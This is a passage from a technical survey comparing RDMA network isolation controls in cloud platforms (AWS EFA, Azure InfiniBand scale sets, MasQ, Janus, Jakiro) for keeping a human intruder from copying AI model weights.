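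AWS (2025) also added five EFA counters in September 2025 for events such as retransmitted packets and unresponsive receivers. The counters help diagnose network faults, but they give totals for a whole device and do not record individual accesses.

### Azure's scale sets

Microsoft's Azure cloud offers RDMA over InfiniBand. Virtual machines (VMs) can communicate over it only if the customer deploys them in the same scale set, which is a group of VMs that Azure manages together, or in the same availability set, another type of VM group. Microsoft's InfiniBand setup guide describes the scale set as the isolation boundary between workloads.

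Azure gives each of these groups its own InfiniBand partition key. Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* says each group keeps its key for as long as it exists, even if the customer adds or removes machines, and that a new group gets a different key, which keeps the groups apart.

Customers separate two jobs on Azure's InfiniBand network by deploying them in different scale sets, not by writing firewall rules. If the jobs need to share weights over RDMA, they have to be in the same scale set. A scale set with InfiniBand can hold 100 VMs by default and 300 if Microsoft raises the limit, so a larger job needs another arrangement. The newest machines in the setup guide are the HBv4 series, so customers with newer GPU machines should confirm that the same limits and boundaries apply.

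Azure customers who use InfiniBand can label partition keys with SELinux, an option that RoCE and EFA don't offer. An administrator should be able to restrict a scale set's key to the serving program, so that a log collector on the same VM can't use it. The administrator would have to update the policy for each new scale set.

The same Microsoft guide removes the limit on locked memory for every user, and with it SELinux's indirect control over memory registration.

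### MasQ's check at setup

Researchers have published designs that apply a customer's own network rules to RDMA. He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MasQ*, start from the fact that all RDMA communication uses at least one queue pair. A cloud provider that controls how queue pairs behave can therefore isolate customers' networks and apply their security rules without handling the data:

1. A program in a VM asks to set up a queue pair.
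2. The VM's driver passes the request to software on the host, outside the VM.
3. The host software checks the virtual network's rules and refuses the request or configures the queue pair.
4. The program then sends and receives through the hardware, without involving the host software again.

He et al. report that data transfers perform almost as well as RDMA on a physical server. An intruder with administrator rights in the VM cannot remove the check, although they could remove an SELinux check in the VM's own kernel.

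Chen and colleagues, who designed the packet filter Janus, object that nothing inspects the packets after setup. An attacker whose queue pair passes the check could later forge packet headers, for example, to take over someone else's connection. Chen and colleagues give MasQ and LITE, the kernel service described earlier, their lowest mark for coverage.

This criticism is correct for forged packets, but it matters less for controlling where weights can go. On an ordinary reliable connection, the queue pair's settings specify the remote machine, and a program cannot change it without another setup request. If the host refuses a connection to an unapproved machine, the program cannot send packets there. The host could also shut down a queue pair when the rules change, as Linux does for SELinux on InfiniBand.

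A setup check is weaker for queue pairs that can send to many machines, because the program chooses a destination for each message. It also cannot stop an attacker who sends forged packets from a machine outside MasQ's control.

The performance case for MasQ's setup-time checks has weakened since 2020. Janus checks every packet but hardly slows large ones, so a provider could use it for bulk copies of model weights. MasQ still has a clear performance advantage for small packets. The two also work well together, with MasQ limiting destinations at connection setup and Janus checking each packet to stop forgeries and separate reads from writes.

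Neither approach identifies the program inside the VM. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier software for managing queue pair creation was designed to provide connections and virtual addresses, and did not tie resources to an identity or limit how many each user could create.

### Jakiro's shared network for RDMA and TCP

Google's customers need separate firewall policies for RDMA and ordinary traffic. ByteDance avoids this with Jakiro, a virtual network card that carries both RDMA and TCP over one virtual network. Security groups apply to both kinds of traffic, so an administrator does not have to keep two sets of rules consistent.

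Liu, Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance report in an abstract in the ACM SIGCOMM 2025 conference programme that Jakiro had run in the company's cloud for a year. RDMA performance was close to that of a physical network in basic tests, supercomputing applications and machine learning training. Jakiro divides bandwidth between RDMA and TCP by set weights. An earlier poster, *Jakiro*, reported negligible overhead.

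A year in production is better evidence that a large cloud can apply security groups to RDMA than a laboratory prototype would be. It does not show that those groups can distinguish RDMA reads from writes, which ordinary firewall rules cannot do.

### How the controls compare

| Control | Where the check sits | What a rule can name | Default | Record of accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google RoCE firewall | Google's virtual network, on incoming packets | Tagged VMs, or every address | All machines on the network can communicate | One entry per allowed connection, without its size |
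| Amazon EFA | Security group of each EFA interface | The group itself | No kernel bypass until the group allows all its own traffic | Packet and byte totals between interfaces, if the customer turns on flow logs |
| Azure InfiniBand | InfiniBand partition | No rules; the customer chooses the scale set | Open within a set, closed between sets | None in Microsoft's setup guides |
| MasQ | Host software, when a program sets up a queue pair | Connections in a virtual network | Depends on the customer's rules | Could cover setup, but not transfers |
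| Jakiro | Virtual network card | Security groups, for RDMA and TCP | Depends on the provider | None described |

The speed of RDMA helps explain why these rules are so coarse. According to Chen and colleagues, the packet filters in today's TCP/IP clouds target speeds of up to 40 gigabits per second and delays of 500 microseconds or more. RDMA networks run at 100 gigabits per second or more, with delays of up to 5 microseconds. Some providers already run their filters on programmable network cards, but those filters match only TCP/IP fields.

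### Separating machines but not programs

All five controls can isolate one customer or group of machines from another. In the example theft, each could stop the copy if the intruder's second machine were outside the serving program's group. If the second machine belonged to the same job, the provider's rules would allow the transfer because the job needs that path.

Operators should therefore keep development machines, monitoring servers and unrelated jobs out of the serving program's group, even when sharing one network would be more convenient.

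All containers and processes in a VM share its tag, security group or partition key, so the provider's network cannot apply different rules to a log collector and a serving program in the same VM. To separate them, the operator has to deny the log collector access to the RDMA device with SELinux or move it to another VM.
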